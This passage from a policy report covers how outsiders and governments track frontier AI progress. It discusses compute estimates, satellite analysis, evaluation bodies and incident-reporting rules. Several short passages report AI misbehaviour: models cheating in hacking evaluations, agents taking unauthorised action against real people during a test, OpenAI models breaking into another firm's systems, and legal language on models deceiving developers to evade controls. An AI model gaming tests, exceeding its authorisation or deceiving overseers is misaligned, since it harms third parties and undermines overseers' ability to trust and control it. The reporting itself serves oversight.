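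METR's figures lend this some support, since the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Part of the rise may also be a one-off jump. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger family than its Opus models, and a larger model can raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found a good fit when the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value. Under the formula above, AI would have to make researchers work about five times as fast to cause even that increase in slope.

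Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a jump and nothing else changed. The public models alone don't rule it out, so outsiders couldn't distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration until METR published the data points for the unreleased models.

The timing also fits gw's explanation that OpenAI had a backlog of research. About five or six months separated the Spud model from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves enough time to clear the backlog and scale up once or twice.

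Each of these explanations is plausible for one company, but neither covers both, since reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss and OpenAI's backlog wouldn't raise Anthropic's scores. Help from AI would explain both. This is only weak evidence for it, because large companies change their methods all the time, and two unrelated improvements in one year wouldn't be a great coincidence. The public evidence probably favours a substantial contribution from AI by two or three to one. Someone who trusts METR's reading of the redacted evidence should favour that explanation more strongly.

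More data will help only if the trends change. If gw is right about a backlog, it will run out, and OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI's help is compounding, Anthropic's scores should rise faster than the recent 29 points a year. A steady 29 points a year would fit nostalgebraist's explanation, but it could also mean that AI is helping more and more while improvements become harder to find.

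A company could learn more by running an experiment to measure AI's contribution to research instead of inferring it from a curve. It could randomly assign some research teams to use only last year's models for a month, then have people who don't know which teams those were judge the results. Those teams would make less progress, but fewer researchers would refuse than if they had to give up AI entirely.

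## What can outsiders learn when AI developers disclose little?

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the most prestigious mathematics competition. Forecasters who judge AI by the models they can use therefore always have a somewhat outdated view of what it can do.

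Redwood Research thinks these gaps have become shorter because companies now compete too hard to leave a finished model unreleased. But even a short gap can matter. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up in its progress from about 1.7 to 1.9. Most outsiders lack the access that Anthropic gave METR and have to rely on what a developer can't easily hide, such as its buildings.

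### Satellite images, permits and power

AI chips give off so much heat that most modern AI data centres have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts use these units to estimate a data centre's power capacity. Free satellite images, which are frequent but coarse, show when a company clears the land and puts on the roofs. Analysts then buy sharper images and count the fans on each cooling unit. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products converts the number and size of the fans into megawatts of heat, then into *IT power*, the electricity available to the computers.

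At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, from which its model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implied about 212 MW. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure. However, it adjusted the model using some of the same figures it uses to check the model's accuracy, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

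Local permits often give the number and size of the backup generators before construction starts, but the plans they describe can change. OpenAI intended to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 gigawatts and then moved the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A power connection is stronger evidence because it is expensive. Abilene's one-gigawatt substation looked nearly finished in January 2026, when only two of the eight buildings were running. The last two probably started up around November.

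Permits are harder to find in many other countries. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, analysts took water vapour, parked cars and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in an image as signs that buildings were operating.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database misses many small sites, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count. Trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI ranked an Amazon site in Indiana first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

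### From megawatts to a training run

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Texas site's IT power at 824 MW in November 2026, or 103 MW for each building. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs. The Nvidia chips there draw about 1.2 kilowatts each, and the rest of the server and the network multiply that by about 1.74:

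824,000 kW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 395,000 chips

Crusoe, which built the site, designed each building for up to 50,000 chips, or 400,000 in total. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* counts 800,000, because Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a board that carries two chips. The lower count is almost certainly right, since the site would have only about one kilowatt for each of 800,000 chips, less than the chip alone draws.

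Each chip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that many developers now use for training. The whole site can therefore do about 2 × 10²¹, as much as a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The computing available for one training run is

maximum speed × share of that speed achieved × share of the site used × seconds of training

| Quantity | Middle estimate | Plausible range |
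|---|---|---|
| IT power, if known only from images | 824 MW | 590–1,150 MW |
| Share of maximum speed achieved | 30% | 23–40% |
| Share of the site used for the run | 50% | 25–100% |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 60–120 days |

The middle values give about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. For comparison, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the four errors are independent, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction, so the run could use anywhere from 1 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ operations.

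The last three rows are rough judgements, and they account for nearly all of the uncertainty. Knowing the site's power exactly would reduce the factor only from 2.4 to 2.3, so sharper satellite images would add very little. A brief statement from OpenAI about how it divides up the site would help a great deal.

Analysts also need to know which chips a data center uses. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power, about a fifth of Abilene's, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 8% of Abilene's computing capacity. An analyst who assumed that Huawei's chips provide as much computing capacity per megawatt as Abilene's Nvidia chips would overestimate the site's capacity by a factor of 2.6.

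### Shipments, customs records and accounts

Chip sales give earlier notice than operating data centers do, because chips are sold before they are used. Epoch AI assumes a gap of about three months. Its *Data Insights* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google. The estimate came out about five weeks after the quarter ended.

Customs records are slower and harder to interpret. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries often record where they think the goods are going, so legal trade through a third port can also create a gap between the two records. Tom's Hardware's *Massive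 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that customs codes alone don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, instead looked for chips named in trade data and government records. This method produces fewer false leads, but C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that those records explicitly mentioned.

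Company accounts show who is paying, which satellite images can't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines financial filings with companies' statements about power and Epoch's own work on data centres. It estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider (1.0 to 2.5 million) because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else.

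### Staff, software and leaks

Hiring can reveal a project long before it produces anything. In late 2023, OpenAI recruited Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's AI chips, to lead its hardware team, almost two years before it announced its own chip with Broadcom. Job adverts give similar notice, but they show only what a company wants to do, and companies later drop some of the projects they advertise for.

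Software repositories give shorter and more reliable notice. In March 2025 programmers began adding support for Alibaba's Qwen3 models to a widely used open-source library, about five weeks before the models came out. This kind of notice is available for developers who publish their models, because they want other people's software to be ready at release. A company that runs its models only on its own servers has no reason to add such support in advance.

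Of these sources, only leaks are likely to reveal an unreleased capability. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned the board about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, which grew out of that work. The lead time was long, but readers could not tell whether the report described a breakthrough or a modest result that had alarmed a few employees.

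A leak becomes more useful when it is specific enough to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared the technical claims in a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with published papers and supply-chain data.

Whistleblowers have so far revealed more about how companies behave than about what their models can do. In 2024, for example, the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. Such agreements help explain why outsiders hear so little.

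### Estimating a model's size from its answers

Anyone who can use a model can look for clues to its size in which factual questions it answers correctly. A fact such as the year a small museum opened can't be worked out by reasoning, so the model has to store it, and experiments suggest that each parameter can hold only about two to four bits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from easy to extremely obscure, and gave them to 93 models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

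Using that relationship to estimate model size gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the largest model in the comparison had 1.6 trillion parameters and very few had more than one trillion. Refusals also distort the results. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 236 billion parameters, compared with about 1.3 trillion for the older Opus 4.6, but Li attributes the drop mainly to the newer model's more frequent refusals.

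Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated models' sizes by asking them to supply the next word in passages from famous books. The method gives only a minimum size, which for GPT-5.4 was 111 billion parameters, compared with Li's estimate of about 1.1 trillion. The minimum can be far below the true size. The method also gave 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters.

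A model's price and speed also give clues to its size, because larger models cost more to run. But they depend on the company's hardware and pricing strategy too, and Li puts the error of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

None of these methods gives the training compute directly. Many current models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula of six operations per parameter per token should count only these *active* parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Someone who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute 18-fold.

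### How much computing went into Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without saying how much computing it had used. Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 10²⁷ operations, based on the company's total chip supply. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a model it identifies as probably Mythos 5.

The Abilene calculation offers a check on these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at 30% of maximum speed for 90 days, these chips could do about 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Reaching the two estimated totals in that time would therefore take 18% and 24% of the company's chips.

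That is possible but rather high. OpenAI spent about half of its computing in 2025 on research and training, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If Anthropic divided its computing similarly, Mythos would have used most of the computing left for final runs. However, a company could well concentrate its chips on one important model for three months. The two estimates agree closely, but if both start from the same public information about Anthropic's chips, their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

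When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. Because the estimate is derived from those scores, it isn't separate evidence of how capable the model is.

### When the facts came out later

In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW in total. That is exactly six times Epoch AI's estimate of 103 MW per building. The match is only a modest success for satellite analysis, because Epoch AI could already compare its estimate with a figure from Crusoe. The announcement was more informative about timing, because images from July had shown roofs on the fifth and sixth buildings but not whether the chips inside were working.

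In early 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic told him that it was not, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (correction reproduced in Willison, 2025). The two statements are consistent, because 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million on H100s at $2 an hour each, running at 40% of their maximum speed.

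The best-known dispute was about DeepSeek, which reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Many people suspected it had used far more because the model was so good. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked the claim. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in the reported 55 days, the chips would have had to run at about 23% of their maximum speed, which is quite ordinary.

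In September 2025 DeepSeek also disclosed in the journal *Nature* that it had spent $294,000 on turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that this training used 512 H800 chips, which Nvidia confirmed it had delivered before US restrictions took effect. At $2 an hour for each chip, the money would pay for about 12 days. The disclosure is consistent with Epoch AI's view that DeepSeek trained cheaply, but the figure comes from DeepSeek itself and excludes the much larger cost of V3.

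SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had invested more than $500 million in hardware. That estimate is compatible with training a model on 2,048 chips, because a company can own or share 50,000 and use only some of them for one model. Much of the public argument compared the cost of one training run with the cost of everything the company owned.

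### Advances that need no new hardware

The people who doubted DeepSeek had correctly noticed that V3 was better than its reported computing would predict. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much computing and did significantly worse on benchmarks. The developer of such a model may have used more chips than it admits, or better training methods, and the model's performance does little to show which. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage to better methods.

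OpenAI's reasoning models present the same difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

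Hardware evidence is most useful for setting an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have used in training. If a developer has only enough chips for 10²⁷ operations, a claim that it has trained a model with 10²⁸ is probably false. But the chips don't show what the finished model can do.

### Does public tracking help rivals?

A free database of data centres mainly helps researchers, journalists and smaller governments, who otherwise have to rely on what developers announce. Some people object that publishing such information also helps competitors and hostile governments, but for data centres this objection is fairly weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis already sells its own satellite-based analysis to companies. Rich rivals can buy it, and large governments have satellites.

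The objection is stronger for chip smuggling, because a smuggler who learns which company names investigators are searching for can register a new one, while a developer can't cheaply disguise a building that gives off hundreds of megawatts of heat. Investigators therefore have good reason to publish their totals but keep some of their methods private.

The case for secrecy is strongest for unreleased capabilities, because knowing that something is possible can save a rival months of doubt. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that long reasoning worked, without explaining how it had trained o1, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A developer could reasonably refuse to publish results about an unreleased capability but report them in confidence to a government.

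## How do governments and international bodies monitor advanced AI?

A developer's confidential report of an unreleased capability is useful only if someone in government understands it. Few governments had such staff in 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments measure AI continuously instead of calling in experts whenever a problem arose. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

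Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to test AI products already in use, follow research through papers and benchmarks, and judge how mature AI was in fields such as cyber attack. A jump in published work on attacking computers, for instance, could prompt more spending on defending them. Officials would test only products that any customer could buy, and Whittlestone and Clark explicitly ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information.

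Governments have since done nearly the opposite of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. Universities and non-profit groups such as Epoch AI do much of the public tracking of research, benchmarks and computing power. The British and American governments have put much of their effort into testing models before release, which requires the privileged access that the proposal ruled out. The change is sensible, because the models on sale don't show everything the leading companies can do, but it makes governments dependent on the companies' cooperation.

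Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without public monitoring, new systems would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried laws. They also expected companies to pay for measurements that suited their own interests, which has happened only in part. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but charitable donors fund much of the work at METR and Epoch AI.

### What each body can see, and who has to act

| Body | What it can see | What it publishes | Who must act |
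|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Some models before release, by agreement | Evaluations and a trends report | Nobody |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Some models before release, by agreement | Selected evaluations | Nobody |
| US framework of 2026 | Models that are strong at hacking, before release | Nothing by mid-October | Nobody, officially |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models it demands from developers | Guidance and a code of practice | Developers must obey its orders, but it need not act on an alert |
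| International AI Safety Report and UN scientific panel | Mainly published research | Reviews of the evidence | Nobody |
| OECD | Published research and news stories | Capability ratings and an incident monitor | Nobody |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Filings from companies with public AI services | Lists of registered services | Many services must register before launch |

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Until the end of 2025, it shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That first trends report gave the public only aggregated results, according to the trade association techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

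In 2026 the institute published more about individual models. It also found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is a useful leading indicator because it suggests how long a government has to prepare after a dangerous skill appears in a closed model.

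Test scores need careful interpretation. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. It also found that letting agents use more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast the most advanced AI appears to be improving. Testing also carries risks. During a routine test in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and then investigated it.

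In the United States, the Commerce Department's CAISI also tests models by agreement with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

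Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which would normally come later. Thirty days is a maximum, so offering two days would still fit the order's wording. The full 30 days would be long enough to fix some software flaws but far too short for the 16-month government response in the earlier example. The order covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous for another reason might never count as a covered model.

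US officials finalised voluntary AI safety tests in early August without saying which metrics they would use or how they would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It was unclear which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. The sharing question matters to Britain because its institute relies on American companies.

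The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Events in June support this view. The government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July. These events look a lot like the hurried rule-making that Whittlestone and Clark predicted.

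The European Union's AI Office has the strongest formal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Its enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties.

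An alert must give reasons. It allows the office to investigate but doesn't require it to, so in the terms used earlier it is a signpost without a trigger. The panel can also ask the office to request information from a developer, which helps when public evidence is suggestive but limited.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how to manage its risks. Its advisers come from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and it endorses no policy, according to its *Second Key Update* (2025). Its writers began publishing these shorter updates because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel of 40 members in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. International reviews like these are most useful to governments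 that have no testers of their own. They are poor at giving early warning, because a capability usually has to appear in public research before reviewers can assess it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried to make AI progress easier for officials to follow. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in 2025, rate AI on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, with human-like performance at the top. The first ratings covered systems from late 2024, about half a year before publication, and put them at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Five broad levels may suit a ministry planning school courses, but AI can change a great deal without reaching the next level.

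The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find reports of AI incidents and hazards in the news. This is quick, but the count can rise either because more incidents happen or because journalists write more about AI. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, had a similar weakness. The monitor also misses incidents that companies keep private.

**China.** Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Officials can therefore block a service, but the assessments mostly cover what it might tell users. A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research would have no public service to register. In July 2026, the chair of a conference in Shanghai issued a statement calling for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement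 there to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it is not yet clear whether the organization will do any monitoring.

### What counts as a reportable incident?

Tests cover the models that developers hand over. Reporting duties are meant to tell governments what happens everywhere else, including inside the companies.

| Place | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
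| New York, due to start in 2027 | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours |
| European Union | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

California's law has applied since January 2026 and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
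- a catastrophic risk materialises, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

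A 2026 incident shows how much these definitions matter. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then found similar incidents of their own that nobody had noticed or disclosed. Nobody died, so most of California's list does not apply. The fourth item might, but only if the models had deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and both points are open to dispute. The EU's code probably covers the break-in as a cybersecurity breach, with a five-day reporting deadline.

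Yet this is the kind of event that a warning system most needs to capture, because it revealed a dangerous ability and a failure of control before anyone was hurt. A definition that requires deaths produces a lagging indicator, like the formal declaration of famine in Somalia.

Matias and Zhang raise further problems with New York's law. It selects models by how much money and computing power went into training them, though the danger also depends on what tools an agent has and where it runs. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can run on a local computer could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model can't see such misuse, so Matias and Zhang want companies that deploy models to report incidents too. They add that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that there is no accepted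 standard for describing an AI incident.

The state duties may not last, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June that bipartisan draft legislation in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Sixteen countries that monitor, six that collect incidents

The broadest comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which used public documents to grade 22 kinds of capacity in 24 countries as of 31 August. It found that 16 countries had stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only seven had them for warning each other and holding joint exercises, six for reporting incidents, and five for controlling how AI is deployed.

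The count of 16 countries is generous. To qualify, a country needed an official body responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report, and either regular publication or a warning issued since 2024. A country could qualify through a cybersecurity agency that had written a report and an advisory about chatbots but had never tested a leading model. The six countries counted for incident reporting met a tougher standard, which required an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of handling a real case.

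The grades also depend on what governments disclose, so they could miss secret arrangements. The same EU rules counted separately for France, Germany and Italy. Chinese institutions did most of the writing, which could raise concerns about bias, but the World Internet Conference publishes its criteria and does not rank countries. The gap between watching and reporting is too wide for a few changed grades to remove.

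Australia has an AI Safety Institute, which agreed in May 2026 to work more closely with the British one. But in September Abigail Bradshaw, head of the country's cyber intelligence agency, said that Australia had an early-warning system for cyber threats but no formal equivalent for AI (Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026)). She wants intelligence agencies to work with AI companies to spot risks early.

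### Should companies report in confidence or in public?

California keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra doubts that anonymity can work for the leading AI companies, because there are so few that people could guess which company was which.

Cotra would rather have companies publish indicator data than share it only with governments, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and need open scientific debate to interpret them. A small agency without enough technical staff might misread the evidence or react too slowly, and the public might not believe its warnings. Cotra asks how governments could have contained COVID-19 if they alone had seen the figures on its spread. Among other things, Cotra proposes that companies publish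 their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, even if they have released nothing new.

The argument for a confidential agency is that it could collect data that companies will not publish. A central bank can compel a commercial bank to reveal its weaknesses and use that information to judge the risk to the whole financial system. Publishing the same information might start a run on the bank. An AI agency could likewise demand test results for unreleased models, or the metrics of AI R&D automation discussed earlier, without passing them to rivals. It would also keep receiving the figures after they became embarrassing, when a company is most likely to stop publishing them.

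Recent evidence supports Cotra's view on interpretation. Within about two weeks of OpenAI publishing its loss record, outsiders had proposed several competing explanations for the bend, probably more than a handful of officials would have thought of. METR got better data through confidential access at Anthropic, but readers can't check its estimate of AI's contribution because the supporting evidence is redacted.

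METR's work also counts against part of Cotra's argument. A very small team produced a useful estimate within three months, so an agency doesn't need to be large if its people are good. Britain's institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. But its first two years of mostly confidential testing offer little evidence that confidential warnings lead to action, because outsiders can't see what ministers did with the results.

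Older industries provide better evidence. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The programme has received more than two million reports and publishes them with the names removed. Confidentiality clearly encourages people to report mistakes, although OpenAI would be much easier to identify among a few rivals than a pilot is among thousands.

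A regulator can compel information and still publish what it learns, as American bank regulators did in 2009. They tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession and published each bank's result. Economists later found that investors had already guessed which banks were short of capital but learned from the results how large the shortfalls were.

The best arrangement therefore depends on the type of data. Benchmark scores and measures of research speed should generally be public, because people disagree about what they mean and rivals gain little from seeing them. Near misses are better reported confidentially first, with the lessons published later, and working methods of attack should stay secret. The American framework, at least on paper, has the drawbacks of both approaches, because it can't compel companies to take part and outsiders can't check its findings.

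Governments may soon need to record where AI chips are, and a confidential register would suit this purpose. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a government can restrain AI development later only if it can still find the hardware. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping the development of more advanced AI, but the point also applies to milder rules. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres. If chips spread widely, tracing them could become nearly impossible, and this might happen without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's public database misses many smaller sites, but an agency with legal powers could ask the owners about them.

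## Why do the signs of AI breakthroughs look clear only afterwards?

After each surprising advance in AI, somebody says the signs were there. Governments and forecasters who want to spot the next advance need to know whether such claims are true. This is hard to judge because everyone who looks back already knows the outcome, and that knowledge changes what they see.

### What knowing the ending does

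The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called *hindsight bias*, in experiments from 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event had ended. The other four groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of them received a false ending.

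In one version, students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. A false report that the Gurkhas had won raised the average for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Across all versions, reporting an outcome raised its average probability in all 24 cases, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its odds. The effect tended to be stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, so it may especially distort how people look back on surprising breakthroughs.

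The ending also changed which facts looked important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Anyone who lists warning signs from past breakthroughs also has to judge which facts were relevant while knowing the outcome.

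Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than people who had not been told an ending. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of people who had never seen an ending, and their guesses for the reported outcome were 8.7 points too high. Asking people to ignore what they know therefore removes very little of the bias.

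People can learn something real from an outcome. In *Hindsight bias*, a short introduction to this early research, Fischhoff says he designed the tasks to separate the bias from such learning. The false endings help separate them, because students who read that the Gurkhas had won changed their answers without learning anything true about the war.

Hindsight bias is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain, so subtracting 10.8 points from a memory would not reliably correct it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a small to moderate effect.

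### Two causes that have nothing to do with memory

A forecaster with a perfect memory could still miss a breakthrough, because many similar signs lead nowhere. Suppose 20 AI papers a year report equally impressive jumps, and one of them leads to a breakthrough. Someone who gives each paper a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, but will later seem to have missed an obvious sign, because people remember that one paper and forget the other 19.

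The meaning of a sign can also depend on a theory that few people accept yet. When computers began to predict text better, a researcher who thought of prediction as autocomplete saw an improvement in autocomplete. Another researcher might have seen progress towards general ability, on the theory that predicting text very well requires some understanding of the world it describes. The two would have given the same data different likelihood ratios.

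Each problem needs its own remedy. Dated forecasts protect against hindsight bias. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said on a 2009 podcast that, for all he knew, superhuman AI was thousands of years away. Critics later found the recording, and in *On being wrong about AI* Aaronson concedes that he should have taken the possibility of rapid change more seriously. Counting similar signs that failed shows how reliable any one of them was. People with rival theories each have to write down what they expect to see next.

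### An alarm that will not ring

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that the signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, will remain disputed until the very end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks nobody in the groups wanted to look frightened. In his view, a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

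He gives five reasons not to wait for such an alarm before working on AI safety:

- **A distant danger can justify work now.** If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in 30 years, people would start preparing at once.
- **Inventions can seem far off just before they arrive, even to their inventors.** In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and in 1942 he produced one.
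- **Progress depends on the people who know most.** Everyone else judges the distance from average knowledge, which says little about what the leading project can do.
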